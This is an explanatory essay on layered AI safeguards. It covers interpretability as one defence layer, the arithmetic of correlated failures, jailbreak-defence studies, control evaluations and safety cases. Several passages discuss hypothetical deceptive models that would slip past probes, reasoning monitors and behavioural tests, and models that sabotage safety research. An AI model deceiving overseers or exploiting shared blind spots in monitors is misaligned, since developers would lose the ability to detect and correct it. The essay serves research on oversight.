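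Nanda was also a core contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's safety plans that came out a month before his post. It describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is to train the model to have the right goals. The second assumes that this has failed and treats the model like an employee who might be a spy, with limited access and constant monitoring. In this plan, interpretability is an "enabler" that could strengthen both lines, rather than a line of defence itself.

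How reliable an interpretability tool needs to be depends on its use. Shah and colleagues think that unreliable tools would often be good enough for investigating a strange failure, helping testers find weaknesses, or serving as a monitor that is cheap to run and passes suspicious cases to a better one. Deciding whether to release a model requires much more confidence, and they write that interpretability "currently seems very far" from providing it. The plan therefore relies on the less demanding uses, although they guess that the benefits of the more demanding ones are significantly larger.

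### What another layer is worth

Engineers who add a safeguard should be able to say how much risk it removes. In AI, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the safeguards fail independently, the calculation is simple. Three that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous cases will all miss the same case

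0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent of the time. Dung and Mai give a more dramatic example, in which ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion.

Now suppose that something defeats all three safeguards at once in 10 per cent of cases, and that each still misses 20 per cent overall. Each must then miss about 11.1 per cent of the remaining cases, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 is 0.2. The share that gets past all three is

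0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10 per cent. Tests of each safeguard by itself would give the same results as before, but nearly 13 times as many dangerous cases would get through.

A developer in this position might want to add a fourth safeguard, and the best choice is not the one with the best score:

| Safeguards | Dangerous cases that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three that each miss 20%, failing independently | 0.8% |
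| Three that each miss 20%, with a shared weakness | 10.1% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 20% and has the same weakness | 10.0% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that misses 50% but fails independently | 5.1% |

The fourth safeguard in the last row catches a dangerous case only half the time, but it halves the remaining risk because its blind spots differ from those of the others. Nanda argues likewise that even an interpretability tool that misses a great deal adds value if it provides some information and its errors are not closely tied to those of the other methods. If the safeguards' errors are not independent, a developer can be certain only that together they miss no more than the best one does, so the other layers may add nothing. *SAGE* (2026) proves this limit for a proposed set of AI safeguards.

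The calculation also assumes that any one safeguard can stop a dangerous case. Nanda suggests using a probe as a cheap first layer that triggers a more expensive check when it fires. The expensive check then never runs on cases the probe misses. If each independently misses 20 per cent of dangerous cases, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and misses 36 per cent, which is worse than either alone. Saving money and reducing false alarms are good reasons to use this arrangement. But its miss rate is not the product of the two miss rates, and a developer who counted it as two layers of protection would be badly mistaken. To get the full benefit, the developer would have to run both checks on every case and act on either alarm, which would produce more false alarms.

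### Whether the layers fail together

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson had several people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. A later study found the same tendency in code by 12 AI models. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Safeguards that all consist of one AI model reading another's text may therefore be less varied than they look.

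Interpretability might do better than black-box methods because it draws on a model's activations rather than its answers. One of Nanda's readers pointed out that commercial models are heavily trained to sound friendly and honest, much more so than the experimental models on which black-box methods do so well. Activations may therefore still be informative when answers no longer are. Nanda agreed in principle, though he thinks some black-box tricks could still work after that training. The advantage would shrink if developers trained on what their tools detect, so Shah and colleagues suggest keeping monitors out of training.

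Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe, judging whether each would be vulnerable to seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or collusion between AI systems. The three methods that fit most easily into current practice, which train a model on feedback from people, other AI systems or weaker supervisors, shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai used representation engineering, a family of methods that includes steering vectors, to represent interpretability, and judged it vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions. They concluded that their analysis tentatively supports Nanda's view of interpretability as one layer among several.

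Those two conditions are that deceptive alignment emerges early in training, and that a model learns the wrong lesson from training and behaves badly in new situations. The three standard methods are vulnerable to both. On this analysis, interpretability adds the least protection against the danger that gave people the strongest reason to look inside models. Dung and Mai think debate between AI systems is a better complement because it could expose a deceptive model. But they call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgement. It also counts the conditions without estimating how likely each one is, even though one likely condition could matter more than five unlikely ones.

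There are a few measurements too, all of them from attacks by users. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven defences against jailbreaks, two of which were probes on a model's activations. The researchers measured how far each pair of defences failed together, using a correlation *φ* that is 0 for independent failures and 1 for defences that always fail on the same attacks. It was positive in all 15 pairs they could measure, from 0.30 to 0.75. For two defences that each miss a fraction *m* of attacks,

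joint misses = *m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*)

If two layers each have a miss rate *m* of 20 per cent and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case 4 per cent of the time. This rises to 8.8 per cent if the correlation between their misses, *φ*, is 0.30, and to 16 per cent if *φ* is 0.75.

When the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, almost every link between failures in different kinds of defence disappeared. This suggests the defences failed together mainly because some attacks are hard for all of them to stop, rather than because they shared a flaw. However, the remaining link changed with how the researchers labelled the results, and they concluded that they could not identify the cause. The cause matters a lot to someone trying to repair the defences, but less to an attacker, who can simply choose the hard attacks.

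A probe may also detect something other than what its name suggests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that one of two probes meant to detect harmful requests largely detected topics. So a probe and a text classifier may fail in the same ways, even though one reads activations and the other reads text.

None of this measures whether the safeguards would fail together against a model that hides its own goals, but they might share some causes of failure. Evan Hubinger's hypothetical model, which has no plan to betray anyone until the opportunity comes, would pass a behavioural test, an inspection of its written reasoning and a scan of its activations. Another of Nanda's readers imagined a model that sincerely thinks people would be better off under its control. A deception probe would have no lie to detect, and anyone reading the model's reasoning for signs of malice might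 find only concern for human welfare.

### Objections to the portfolio

#### Evidence that nobody else believes

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed with most of Nanda's post and said that the emphasis on interpretability had dismayed him for years. But he raised a problem that Nanda had not discussed. A developer who finds a deceptive model may need to convince other people, and Shlegeris is sceptical that evidence from inside the model would do so. A company's board would have more trouble understanding a graph showing that a feature labelled "concealment" was active than a record of the model deleting files, particularly if a delay would be very expensive. Shlegeris added that interpretability doesn't obviously help developers who already know that a model is scheming and want to use it safely anyway.

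One reader replied with the example of a model that writes a cake recipe while its activations represent advanced bioengineering. That would worry most people, if they trusted the labels on those activations. Nanda's more practical suggestion is to use interpretability to form a hypothesis and then confirm it in other ways. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 produced evidence of this kind, because people can assess a change in behaviour without understanding features, if they trust that steering did not just damage the model. Shlegeris's objection still applies where no such confirmation is possible.

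The portfolio may also lose another layer, which is reading a model's written reasoning. Nanda considers this an easier gain than interpretability, but Shlegeris thinks it reasonably likely that the most worrying models will reason in a form that people cannot read. Nanda guessed in July 2025 that the method would stay valuable for another one to three years, until sometime between mid-2026 and mid-2028. If it fails, tools that read activations will have fewer other methods to support them.

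#### A weak layer that makes people careless

In the calculations above, adding a safeguard never increases the number of cases that get through. In practice it can, because people may relax once they have it. Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards that each miss 20 per cent, and one of them is a slow review by experts. The developer buys a probe that misses 90 per cent of dangerous cases, is impressed by its low rate of false alarms, and cancels the review. The joint miss rate rises from 0.8 per cent to

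0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036

or 3.6 per cent. One commenter feared this kind of overconfidence about interpretability in particular, and wanted researchers to put serious effort into finding out what their methods miss. The same thing could happen with any safeguard. But interpretability may be more tempting than most, since people readily take a picture of a model's "thoughts" for the whole of its thinking.

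#### Several weak arguments do not make a guarantee

Nanda says in his post that a portfolio falls short of assurance. In theory, layers could provide assurance if they failed independently. Three such safeguards that each miss 10 per cent would jointly miss 0.1 per cent, which matches his standard of 99.9 per cent if that figure is read as a catch rate. A developer could measure each safeguard's miss rate fairly well with a few hundred confirmed cases.

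But the developer would also have to show that the safeguards fail independently. A shared weakness that appeared in only one case in 500 would break the standard, and a few hundred test cases might well not include it. Testing all three safeguards together would measure the joint miss rate directly, but it would take about 3,000 confirmed cases without a joint miss to support a rate of 0.1 per cent, the same number as for a single safeguard. Adding layers reduces the risk, but proving that the risk is very low still takes as much evidence, unless there is some other good reason to believe that the layers fail independently.

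#### Safeguards that only delay the problem

Supporters of deeper understanding complain that a portfolio would still leave people relying on systems they don't understand. One commenter thought that about half of interpretability's value lies in clarifying ideas such as "goal" and "deception", which counting caught cases would not measure. If that is right, judging interpretability as a layer undervalues it.

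Nanda replies that safeguards can be very useful even if they would not work on superintelligence. The first AI systems able to transform the economy or do research will probably be easier to check than their successors, but still dangerous without checks. In the interview he suggested that if people can be fairly confident that such a system is not sabotaging them, the system might help them become more confident about the next one, though he was unsure that this would work. The portfolio could therefore lead to something better. But wrongly trusting a system would be a serious mistake, because one that did sabotage the research could weaken the safeguards on every later system.

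The field can pursue both approaches. A developer can use a portfolio to decide what to do with a model that is ready for release, while research into deeper understanding is aimed at what the field might know in ten years. The two approaches compete for researchers and money, and the calculations above can't determine how to divide these between them.

### What a developer or regulator could claim

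Shah and colleagues distinguish four arguments that a developer might use in a safety case about misalignment: that the model is unable to cause serious harm, that people can notice and stop any harm it attempts, that its training gave it no reason to develop bad goals, or that researchers understand it well enough to certify that its outputs are safe. They warn that the first argument may soon stop applying to new models, and say they are far from being able to make the last one.

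On the portfolio view, interpretability mainly supports the argument that people would notice and stop an attempt to cause harm. Developers can test that argument with a control evaluation, in which testers make the model attempt something harmful and count how often it gets past all the safeguards. This is a better test of monitors that read a model's actions than of probes, which read its activations, because sabotage that testers request may produce different activations from sabotage that the model plans itself.

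A developer's properly limited claim might read, with invented numbers, "In 2,000 attempts at sabotage by our testers, 14 got past all three of our safeguards, nine of them for the same reason. We do not know the rate for sabotage that a model plans for itself." The developer could add that a probe caught 30 attempts the other safeguards missed, which would show what interpretability contributed. It could not honestly multiply the three safeguards' miss rates to get an overall rate, or conclude that the model is not deceptive just because nobody found any deception.

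According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a safety case in industries such as aviation requires the developer to show that risk stays below a limit set by the regulator. An AI regulator could therefore ask for the safeguards' joint results and a list of what the safeguards have in common. *SAGE* names training data, underlying models, definitions of what counts as harmful, and infrastructure as causes of layers failing together. The regulator could also ask whether the developer had trained the model on any of the tools now used to show that it is safe.

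The report recommends defence in depth but says it is unlikely to be sufficient by itself, partly because the approach focuses on accidents and malfunctions. A regulator might find that the evidence supports a joint miss rate of one in 100 when the limit is one in 10,000. It could then allow the model only in settings where a miss would do little damage, or wait for better evidence. Adding safeguards would not show that the limit had been met unless somebody had tested them all together.
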